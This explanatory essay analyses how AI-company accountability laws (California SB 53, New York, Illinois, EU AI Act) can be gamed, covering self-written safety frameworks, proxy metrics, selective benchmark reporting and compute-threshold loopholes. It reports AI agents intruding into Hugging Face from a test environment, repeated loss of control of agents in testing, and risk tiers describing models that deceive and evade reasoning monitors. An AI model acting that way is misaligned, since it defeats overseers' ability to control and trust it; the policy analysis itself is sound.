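# Designing accountability mechanisms that AI companies cannot game

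## What accountability for AI companies requires, and what gaming it means

Accountability mechanisms for AI companies are rules and institutions that require them to show how they handle the dangers of their models, and that penalize companies that handle them badly. The legal mechanisms are new. California passed a law on the most capable models in September 2025, New York and Illinois followed, and in August 2026 the European Union began to enforce the parts of its AI Act that cover such models. Together, these laws require companies to publish safety rules, describe their tests, report serious incidents and, in Illinois from 2028, undergo a yearly independent audit. A company can formally comply with all of these requirements without reducing the danger. This is *gaming*, which means meeting the letter of a requirement in a way that defeats its purpose.

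These companies train foundation models, which learn from broad data and can be used for many different tasks. The most capable of these are *frontier models*, and a company that trains one is a *frontier developer*. Capability is hard to measure directly, so the three US states use *training compute* instead, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The text of California's statute, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts later rounds of training as well as the first. Ten thousand chips that each perform a thousand trillion operations a second would take about 116 days to reach it. Most of the duties apply only to *large* frontier developers, whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million.

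An *evaluation* tests what a model can do, such as guide a novice through making a pathogen, or what it tends to do, such as deceive the people who monitor it. A *system card* is the report that a company publishes with a new model, describing the model's tests and safeguards. A *safety framework* (the state laws call it a "frontier AI framework") is a standing document for all of a company's frontier models that sets out which dangers the company tests for and what it will do about them. The state laws concern "catastrophic risk", which they define as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion of property damage, by helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or escaping control.

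### Why the evidence comes from the company

Anyone can put questions to a released model, but the rest of the evidence is on the company's machines: the model's internal parameters, the training data, the records of failed tests, and the version without safeguards. Before release, outsiders can examine nothing unless the company grants access, and some models are only ever used internally by the company's staff. The three states treat internal use as a separate risk and require large developers to send summaries of their assessments of it, but the developers make the assessments and write the summaries themselves.

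AI companies also have more technical expertise than the government bodies that oversee them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes California's approach as a bargain. Because frontier companies hold much of the relevant technical knowledge, they design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies have the power to verify their claims. Verification therefore starts from whatever the company has chosen to disclose.

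An episode from the summer of 2026 shows this dependence. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had intruded into another company's systems from a test environment. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, says that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur on the AI Act, complained afterwards that the EU had learned of the matter from a corporate blog post. The European Commission did not yet have its powers to demand documents and examine models, which it gained some days later, on 2 August. But even with those powers, officials must first know enough to ask, and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible for using them has 36 people.

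The company that supplies the evidence also has a reason to provide less of it. Suppose a thorough evaluation takes six weeks and a hurried one takes two. If the company waits the extra month, it gives competitors a head start and loses sales, and perhaps customers who settle on a competitor's model and stay with it. The company bears all of these losses, while the public gets most of the benefit, because much of the harm from a missed danger would fall on people outside the company. Well-intentioned executives still face this pressure, because their intentions don't affect when competitors release their models.

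Companies also have incentives to take safety seriously, since a visible disaster could ruin them and safety-minded staff can leave. The major developers had adopted safety frameworks before any state required them to, as California's legislature acknowledged in the findings that open SB 53. But the legislature also found that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently, and gave this as its reason for making the reports compulsory. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends compulsory transparency over detailed commands, arguing that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. This is a serious argument, but without detailed rules, companies decide much of what their own duties require.

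### The five links

To hold a company to account, a mechanism needs a duty, a measurement, a check by someone other than the company, a way for hidden facts to surface, and a consequence. For example, a rule might aim to stop the release of a model that would help someone build a biological weapon.

The duty might be to assess every new model for this danger and not release it until adequate safeguards are in place. A duty fails when a company can satisfy its wording without reducing the danger, for example when the rule requires a testing policy but no tests.

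A measurement turns the duty into something people can observe, in this case perhaps the model's score on a set of laboratory problems. It fails when the company can change the number without changing what it represents. The compute count that determines whether a law applies is also a measurement, and for now mainly the developer can make it. California requires its Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from 2027 and to consider whether parties other than the developer can verify who falls under them.

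Someone outside the company then repeats the measurement or examines how the company made it. This check fails when the checker depends on the company for fees, access or information and so reports only what suits the company. A company that advertises the result of such a check as proof of safety is audit-washing.

Even an honest checker examines only what the terms of the job cover. Employees are often the first to know what has gone wrong, so an accountability mechanism needs a way for people to report facts that nobody thought to request. The Commission has opened three such channels, according to 高: a complaints tool for the public, a procedure for businesses that build on general-purpose models, and a confidential channel for whistleblowers. Such a channel fails when the people who know something would lose more by speaking than by keeping quiet.

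The consequence may be a fine, an order to fix the fault, or removing the model from the market. It fails when nobody imposes it, or when it costs the company less than compliance would have.

A strong link in the chain of accountability does little to make up for a weak one. A large fine deters nobody if no one can discover the violation, and a thorough audit changes little if the company is free to ignore it. A company looking for the easiest way around a law will find its weakest point, so the average quality of the law's provisions is a poor guide to how well it will work. The three state laws share most of their wording and differ mainly in the middle of the chain. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), only Illinois requires an independent audit, and New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

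### Gaming and its neighbours

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish seven facts with a new model: the company's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. A company could report all seven accurately without telling readers how dangerous the model is. Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, but the statute sets no minimum level of detail.

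Developers could also game the timetable for reports on internal use. California requires these reports every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies in writing. A developer that specified one report a year, and gave a plausible reason, would arguably comply with the letter of the law, although models can change a great deal in a year. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* narrows this loophole by requiring the state office to agree to any different schedule a developer requests.

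Gaming differs from open breach and concealment because a company can game a rule without violating it or hiding anything. In an open breach, a company publishes no framework or files no report. Anyone can see the violation, and the remedy is to enforce the rule. In concealment, the company hides a violation, for example by keeping silent about an incident it knows it must report or by misstating a test result, and the remedy is detection. More inspectors and higher fines do not by themselves stop gaming. Somebody has to change the rule or judge the company's conduct against the rule's purpose.

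Companies can also influence a rule before they have to comply with it. A company that persuades legislators to raise a threshold can then comply honestly with the weakened law. New York's RAISE Act shows how much a law's text can change. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 with a memorandum complaining that it lacked specificity. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it into line with California's law. The amending bill, as the New York State Senate printed it, repealed the entire original article, replaced it with a new one and set the starting date at 1 January 2027. Such rewriting is ordinary lawmaking and does not on its own show that the industry was behind it.

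The lines between complying with a rule, gaming it and breaking it are less clear in practice. All three states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that publishes only its flattering results may think it is gaming the rule when it is already breaking it. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which leaves plenty of room for argument. Redactions are also hard to judge, because readers cannot see what was removed. A developer may redact what it must to protect trade secrets or security, but it breaks the law if it redacts information that is merely embarrassing.

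A company can game a rule in this sense without intending to. A compliance department that fills in forms diligently without considering their purpose can defeat the rule as thoroughly as a cynical one. But a rule can be gamed only if it has an identifiable purpose, and people can assume a law is meant to do more than it is. California's legislators wrote that they intended SB 53 "to create more transparency", and that safety would depend in part on the developers' own care. A company that candidly disclosed a reckless practice would be dangerous, but it would not be gaming the law's disclosure rules.

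### What "cannot be gamed" can mean

No written rule covers every case. Rule-makers describe the situations they foresee, companies know their models better than rule-makers do, and the models change between drafting and enforcement. Legislators could close every gap with a command as broad as "be safe", but neither companies nor courts could tell in advance what would violate it, and much would depend on the discretion of officials, whom companies can also try to influence. Some gap between a rule's wording and its purpose always remains, but designers can make exploiting it less worthwhile.

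Let *S* be what a company saves by not complying in substance, including the sales that a delay would have cost it. Let *E* be the expense of keeping up the appearance of compliance, *p* the probability that someone detects the conduct and makes it count, and *L* the company's loss if that happens. Gaming then pays, on average, when

*S* − *E* > *p* × *L*

In an invented example, skipping a proper evaluation saves a company $20 million, and a convincing substitute costs $2 million. If the chance of detection is one in ten, the loss from being caught has to exceed $180 million before honest compliance is cheaper. If the chance is one in two, the loss has to exceed $36 million. California's maximum penalty of $1 million for a single violation is far below either figure, so deterrence here would have to come from something else, such as lost customers or a forced delay.

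Designers can change any of the four quantities. Making compliance cheaper and clearer lowers *S*. Tests that the company cannot see in advance raise *E*, because they are harder to pass without doing the real work. Unannounced second measurements and protected insiders raise *p*, and penalties raise *L*. These last two levers are weaker when the company has broken no rule, because a court cannot fine it for complying and *L* shrinks to the loss from embarrassment. Legislators who want penalties to deter gaming must therefore first make the gaming a violation, as the ban on misleading statements does in part.

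The inequality is a guide for designing rules, not a forecast of behaviour, because a company acts on its own estimates of *p* and *L*, which may be too optimistic. A company that expects to fail unless it releases first may also discount any penalty that would arrive after its collapse. A rule that "cannot be gamed" therefore means one under which gaming would leave most companies worse off than complying, most of the time.

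### The laws in December 2026

Only two of the four laws already bind companies. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). Illinois was the last of the states to enact its law. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). President Trump had ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws, but by June the White House had given no sign that it had taken any state to court, according to AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*.

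The EU's AI Act covers much more than the state laws do, including the labelling of deepfakes and the use of AI in hiring. Frontier developers fall under its rules for general-purpose models, which place extra duties on the most advanced models. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists these extra duties. The rules have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover until a year later.

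| Law | Whom it covers | What it demands | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model, report critical safety incidents | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Much the same as California, plus a disclosure statement filed with the state | 1 January 2027 |
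| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | Much the same as New York, plus a yearly independent audit | 1 January 2027 for disclosure statements; 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties for the most advanced | Document the model, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training content; for the most advanced, also address risks such as loss of control | 2 August 2025; enforceable from 2 August 2026 |

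## Safety rules that companies write for themselves

Under California's SB 53, large frontier developers write most of their own duties. Each must publish a safety framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors, and the dangers of using models internally. The statute, as AGORA reproduces it, leaves the content of these approaches open. For example, a developer has to explain how it sets thresholds, but the law doesn't require any particular one.

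The developer then publishes the framework on its website and must comply with it. With each new model, it must provide risk summaries that cover its assessments under the framework, their results and the role of outside evaluators. These summaries can appear in the system card. The developer must review the framework once a year and may change it at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

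This arrangement rewards vagueness. Suppose one company promises to withhold any model that helps more than a fifth of novices complete a set of pathogen-making tasks, and another promises "appropriate evaluations and proportionate safeguards". Both run the same hurried test, get the same bad result and release their models anyway. The first company has broken the law, while the second can argue that it kept its promise. A lawyer would advise either company to use the second wording, because each precise promise adds a way to break the law, and SB 53 doesn't reward companies for making one.

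The first public dispute under the law came within six weeks of its taking effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under the Preparedness Framework, its safety framework at the time. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, said this rating required safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It also said it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy and relied on proxy tests. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the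 documents and did not find them ambiguous.

Whoever was right, the ambiguity helped the company that wrote the sentence. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks, and its good-faith exemption further favours the company.

### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and named it as its framework under California law. It covers four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Preparedness Framework stayed in force, partly for practices that go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI called the older document the foundation of its approach and said the new one applies the relevant parts to "specific regulatory obligations". Having two documents lets a company keep its more ambitious promises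 in the one that it does not regard as its legal framework.

The new framework sorts models into three risk tiers. For loss of control, a tier 1 model deceives only in narrow situations where testers have prompted it heavily. A tier 2 model can reliably evade several methods of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning. At tier 3, monitoring can no longer reliably show whether the model is evading human control. OpenAI says it reviews the tiers when it decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable.

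OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them. The Midas Project alleged that the company had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. Its main complaint was that OpenAI had published no assessment of loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had rated the recent models under its older Preparedness Framework and given Astra the highest cyber rating, "critical", but the Midas Project said that this framework has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that the new framework explains how its existing practices align with regulatory requirements.

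The complaint about the missing tiers is strong, but it is weaker if it implies that OpenAI ignored the danger. The table of contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists more than 25 pages on whether people can monitor the model, including tests of whether it can evade a monitor, and outside evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute. Those tests are directly relevant to the line between tier 1 and tier 2. But OpenAI did not give readers its conclusion about which side of the line Astra fell on, and under the framework that conclusion feeds into the decision to release.

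The framework also gives OpenAI more discretion than the news coverage suggested. It has no tiers for manipulation, attaches no particular safeguard to any tier and calls most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory". It says that OpenAI uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and publishes details of its assessments in system cards "or in other reporting". Forlini, by contrast, describes a commitment to assign a tier in each of the four categories, with set safeguards for each tier.

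These phrases weaken the statute as well as the framework. SB 53 requires a developer to summarise the assessments it conducted under its framework. If OpenAI assigned tiers and left them out of its summaries, it probably broke that rule, but if it decided that tiers were not practicable for these models, it can argue that there was nothing to summarise. Outsiders cannot tell which happened. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published two months after the complaint, again arranges its capability assessments by the Preparedness Framework's categories.

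Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws on its title page, but not SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", misled the public about its safeguards and answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Bonta wants a court to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem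 that every major lab has identified, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

A company that writes its own safety rules also decides what they cover. OpenAI's framework covers models that the company has released, and internal ones only "in some cases". The models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental versions in a research environment, so the framework may not have covered them. The attorney general's choice of laws addresses this weakness, because nuisance law does not depend on how a company defines the scope of its promises.

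### Changing a promise instead of breaking it

A company can also withdraw a precise commitment that it finds too burdensome. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026, Anthropic removed the commitment to pause even if its competitors did not. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might become less safe. It also said that a single company could hardly achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. It replaced the pledge with published safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

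Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, warned in an interview with TIME that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Anthropic has a point that a company that pauses alone loses ground to its competitors, but the same reasoning applies to almost any promise that puts a company at a disadvantage, and it becomes more persuasive as competition intensifies, which is when a pause would matter most. Under SB 53, a developer can drop a pledge from its statutory framework without anyone's consent, though it must publish an explanation within 30 days. It could arguably loosen a rule, release a model under the looser version and publish the change up to a month later.

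### What banks did with their own risk models

Banking offers better evidence than AI on what happens when companies help set their own rules, because loans default often enough for researchers to check banks' estimates of risk. Regulators require a bank to fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, so that losses do not fall on depositors. This *capital requirement* is costly for the bank. Under the simplest version of the international Basel rules, a €100 loan to an unrated company needs €8 of capital. The Basel II reform, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks use their own models to estimate each borrower's probability of default. A formula used this estimate to set the capital requirement, so a lower estimate meant the bank needed less capital.

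Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied the results in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2016), using loan-level data from Germany. Banks that adopted the new approach moved their loan portfolios in stages, so for some years the same bank held loans under both systems. The researchers could therefore compare loans within one bank, and compare what different banks reported about the same borrower, which rules out many other explanations for a difference.

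Actual default rates exceeded the banks' estimates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under the model-based approach defaulted more often than the others and lost more money, yet carried lower capital requirements. Honest error could explain part of this, since the financial crisis surprised nearly everyone. But the banks also charged higher interest on the loans their models rated as safe, which suggests their loan officers knew about the risk that the regulatory estimates left out.

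German banks faced tighter controls than AI companies do. Supervisors had to approve a bank's model before the bank could use it, and later defaults showed whether its risk estimates had been reasonable. A frontier developer needs no approval for its framework, and catastrophes are too rare to show whether it has underestimated their probability. But a bank saved money on every loan whose risk it understated, while a developer gains from a vague framework only when a more precise one would have constrained it. The banking study is therefore good evidence that companies respond to this incentive even under supervision, but not of how large the effect would be in AI.

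### The case for letting companies write them

Under *management-based regulation*, a regulator requires companies to analyse their own hazards, write a plan and follow it, rather than prescribing a technology, such as a particular filter, or a result, such as a limit on emissions. Many countries regulate food safety this way. A processing plant identifies the points where contamination could enter, sets limits for each and keeps records. In the standard analysis, *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), the legal scholar Cary Coglianese and the political scientist David Lazer argued that the approach suits industries where companies differ too much for one prescription to fit all and where the regulator cannot easily measure the result. Both conditions hold for frontier AI. The main difficulty they noted is that people disagree about what good management is, so regulators have to involve themselves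 at several stages of a company's work.

Speed of change, the reason that John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) gave for preferring transparency rules, strengthens the argument. Ziosi and colleagues, in their Carnegie report, describe a dilemma for legislators: acting too early can entrench rules that do not work, and waiting can leave the public exposed. They defend SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for better rules, and they count the level of detail in frameworks among the choices that California still has to make. (One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers OpenAI.)

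Companies sometimes follow their own rules even when doing so slows their work. In August 2026, OpenAI said that Astra had reached a critical cyber threshold and that it had paused some internal work on the model until stronger security was in place. The company said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Fortune, 2026). The evidence for the pause is OpenAI's own statement, but a purely cosmetic framework would not have led to a pause.

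These arguments justify letting companies choose their tests and safeguards, but they give much less reason to let companies decide whether to test at all, publish the results, or allow anyone to check them. Those questions require little technical expertise, and the answers do not go out of date when a new model appears.

Bank regulators eventually divided the work in a similar way. In 2017 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, let banks keep using their internal models but added a floor. Once the floor is fully in force, a bank's own models cannot reduce its total risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines its required capital, below 72.5% of what the standard formula would give. A bank can still gain from a better model, but the floor limits how much it can gain by understating its risks.

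California may be moving towards setting its own minimum standards. On 18 November 2026, two days after the attorney general sued OpenAI, the state's Government Operations Agency recommended that the state, rather than companies, set baseline standards for all AI developers. The agency's report, summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), also proposes independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and state authority to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI. The agency consulted four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, who studies the design of regulatory systems. These are recommendations, and the effect of a baseline would depend on its wording. A state standard that called for "appropriate" testing would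 have the same fault as the company frameworks. The legislature has also retreated from outside checks before. SB 53 lost a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

### Rewriting a vague commitment

An outsider can observe a breach if the commitment specifies its trigger, the action the company must take, the deadline, the evidence the company must leave and who checks that evidence. OpenAI's promise to use risk tiers is a useful example because each of these parts appears somewhere in its framework in a form that is hard to violate. The rewritten version below is an illustration, and its time limits are invented.

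| Part | OpenAI's wording | A version that can be broken |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Models deployed externally, "and in some cases internally" | Every new or substantially modified frontier model, before release and before any internal use other than the tests themselves |
| Action | Estimates risk using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" | Assign a tier from 1 to 3 for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control; if the evidence cannot rule out a higher tier, assign the higher one; without all three tiers, no release or internal use |
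| Deadline | Publishes details "when a model launches" | Publish the tiers no later than the moment of release; for internal use, send them to the state within seven days |
| Evidence | "in system cards or in other reporting" | State in the system card each tier and the test results that decided it; keep the full record for five years |
| Verifier | "may solicit and obtain input from external experts" | An assessor approved by the state sees the full record and publishes, within 30 days of release, whether it supports the tiers |

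The rule about higher tiers comes from OpenAI's own practice. According to its framework, the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. The rewrite makes this practice mandatory.

Under this version, anyone who read the Astra system card on release day could have seen a breach without needing a subpoena or having to settle what "practicable" means. OpenAI would still have chosen the tests. The clause should also say that a looser version takes effect only after publication and does not apply to a model the company has already begun to assess. Otherwise, a developer that expected an inconvenient tier could loosen the clause first.

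The rewrite would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which began during testing, so the containment of test environments needs a separate clause. The rewrite would also put a company in breach for missing the seven-day limit by a few hours, even if nobody was in danger, and a company that adopted such wording alone would take on a legal risk that its competitors avoid. A state baseline removes that disadvantage by requiring the same form of commitment from every company. Until someone specifies how to measure whether a model evades detection "reliably", a company that wanted a lower tier could still dispute whether its model fits the tier description.

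## Choosing metrics and thresholds

A word like "reliably" becomes enforceable only when someone attaches a measurement and a threshold to it. For example, a regulator might require that a monitor catch at least 95% of sabotage attempts in a standard test. The catch rate is a *proxy metric*, a quantity people measure because they cannot directly measure what matters, in this case whether the model could escape human control. A high catch rate may be good evidence of safety before the rule exists, but once a release depends on it, the company has a reason to raise the rate in ways that leave the danger unchanged.

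*Goodhart's law* holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its popular form in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart described the problem in 1975, while working at the Bank of England. British officials had relied on a stable relationship between interest rates and the money supply, which broke down when they tried to steer the economy with it.

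The psychologist Donald Campbell, who studied social programmes, described a second kind of damage. *Campbell's law* holds that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the number, and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to measure. In his example, when test scores become the goal of teaching, they become a worse measure of what pupils know, and the teaching gets worse too.

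### Why effort moves to what is measured

Neither law explains how much damage to expect. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom supplied a mechanism in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In a simple version of their model, a worker divides effort between a task that the employer can measure, *t*₁, and one that the employer cannot, *t*₂. The worker earns a fixed wage plus a bonus of *α* for each measured unit, and the personal cost of the work, *C*, depends only on total effort. One more unit of effort then brings the worker

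*α* − *C*′(*t*₁ + *t*₂) on the measured task, and −*C*′(*t*₁ + *t*₂) on the unmeasured task.

Effort on the measured task earns the worker *α* more than effort on the other task, however the worker divides the time, so any bonus draws all the effort to the measured task. Without a bonus, a worker who is willing to do a certain amount of work anyway has no reason to neglect either task. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that if the job is worthless unless both tasks get done, the employer does best to pay a flat wage.

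The same thing can happen with a safety test. Suppose a developer has 100 engineer-weeks before a release and a model that scores 40 on a published test. Each week of real safety work adds 0.1 points. Each week of tuning the model to that particular test adds 0.3 points and makes nobody safer. With *s* weeks of safety work and *t* weeks of tuning,

score = 40 + 0.1*s* + 0.3*t*, where *s* + *t* = 100.

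Suppose also that the company is conscientious and tunes only as much as it must to pass.

| Pass mark | Weeks of tuning | Weeks of real safety work |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 100 |
| 60 | 50 | 50 |
| 66 | 80 | 20 |
| 70 | 100 | 0 |

If a regulator responded to public worry by raising the pass mark from 50 to 70, scores would rise by 20 points while real safety work fell to nothing. A cynical company would do no real safety work even with a pass mark of 50, since it could reach that score with 34 weeks of tuning.

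The regulator would do better to make tuning less effective. If the company could not see the test in advance and a week of tuning added only 0.05 points, safety work would be the faster way to reach any pass mark, even for a company that cared only about passing. Reaching 60 through safety work would still take 200 weeks.

A real company would probably shift only part of its effort to tuning, not all of it as in the example, because tuning usually brings smaller gains the longer it goes on and some of it also makes the AI model safer. The example also depends on the tasks competing for the same time. The conflict disappears where doing the real work is the easiest way to get a good score.

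### Waiting times in English hospitals

In 2001 the British government began giving each hospital trust in England a rating of zero to three stars, based largely on waiting times. Managers of trusts with no stars risked losing their jobs. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood examined the results in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006). One target was for patients to spend no more than four hours in an emergency department. In 2002, 23% of patients stayed longer, and by the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did.

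Part of this improvement was gaming. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside, because the four hours began only when the patient came in. Others drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring performance. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. The hospital had shifted effort from unmeasured care to measured care, as the multitask model predicts.

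But the targets also achieved much of what the government wanted. Carol Propper and colleagues, in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2010), compared England with Scotland, which had no such regime. They found that the targets shortened waits for planned treatment, with no sign that other aspects of care had suffered overall. The harm at the eye hospital does not seem to have been typical.

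The benefits of hospital targets carry over to AI less well than the problems do. A shorter wait helps a patient even if the hospital reduced it only to meet the target, whereas a higher score on a safety test is valuable only if it reflects a safer model.

### The best of 27 tries

A company can also improve a score without changing the model at all, by measuring many times and publishing the best result. Shivalika Singh and colleagues documented this in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of Chatbot Arena. On that website, users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine a public ranking. The researchers found that a few large companies could test many versions privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. (It also submitted a version that differed from the one it released, which is a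 separate trick.)

Such scores contain luck. When the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, the copies finished 17 points apart. Suppose that 27 versions are all equally good and that their scores differ only by random error with a normal, bell-shaped distribution. A single score has a probability of 0.977 of landing less than two standard deviations above the average. The probability that all 27 do so is

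0.977²⁷ ≈ 0.53,

so nearly half the time at least one version lands higher. The average position of the best of them is

∫ *z* · 27*φ*(*z*)*Φ*(*z*)²⁶ d*z* ≈ 2.0

standard deviations above the average, where *φ* is the density of the normal curve and *Φ* the probability of falling below *z*. If the random error has a standard deviation of 10 points, the company gains about 20 points by luck alone. The first few tries contribute the most. The best of 5 lies 1.2 standard deviations above the average and the best of 100 only 2.5 above, so a cap on the number of tries would have to be very low to help much.

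Meta's versions presumably differed in quality, so picking the best one was partly a sound choice. The leaderboard's operators disputed the size of the effect, and a model that stays on the site after release keeps collecting votes, which reduce the influence of early luck. A safety test result in a system card is not corrected by later data in this way. A developer that runs a dangerous-capability test with 27 different sets of instructions and reports only the lowest result makes the model look two standard deviations less dangerous than its average, and readers cannot know about the other 26 results. A rule could require the developer to state in advance how many runs it will make and publish all the results, or to run the chosen version once more and publish the new score, which is not biased by selection.

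### Training compute as a legal threshold

The laws must determine which models count as frontier models before anyone has tested them, so they cannot rely on test scores. They can use training compute instead. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the most thorough case for this. Researchers have found *scaling laws* that relate a model's training compute to how well it predicts text, and models that predict text better tend to be more capable. A developer can estimate compute before training begins and calculate it easily, and the company that rents out the chips can confirm the figure without seeing the model. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold also exempts small developers.

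Heim and Koessler also thought that compute was hard to game, because a developer that uses less of it will generally end up with a weaker, and therefore less dangerous, model. They still recommended compute only as an initial filter to select the models that deserve scrutiny. Capability tests would then help decide what safeguards each model needs.

When a threshold is used as a filter, missing a dangerous model is a more serious error than catching a harmless one. The developer of a harmless model does some unnecessary paperwork, but a dangerous model that falls below the threshold receives none of the later scrutiny.

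The easiest way for a developer to stay below a compute threshold is to count less of the compute it used. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) criticises the guidelines of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for allowing developers to leave out discarded branches of their work. Suppose a company trains four versions of a model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations each and releases the best. The total of 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations is above California's threshold, but the company stays well below it if it counts only the released version. The paper proposes counting everything the project used, except resources that others have made freely available and work that serves only to reduce risks to society. The exception for free resources needs a safeguard, because a developer could openly release a half-finished model and then build on it without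 counting the operations already used to train it.

*Distillation* creates a larger gap. A small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher", which takes far less compute than learning from raw data. Casper and colleagues point to the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whose developers reported direct costs of less than $6 million, excluding the training of the more powerful model from which V3 had learned. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that reusing a model in such ways can save up to about 90% of the compute. A student trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations might therefore match a model trained from scratch with 5 × 10²⁶.

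Developers can also move computation from training to *inference*, the work a model does each time it answers. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that, within certain limits, spending 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute on each answer can usually replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. Answers produced this way are expensive, but somebody who wants help with one cyberattack may need only a few.

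SB 53 closes some of these gaps. Its compute count includes later rounds of training, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by training a model to just below it and adding the rest later. But the definition does not mention compute used for a separate teacher model, discarded versions or inference.

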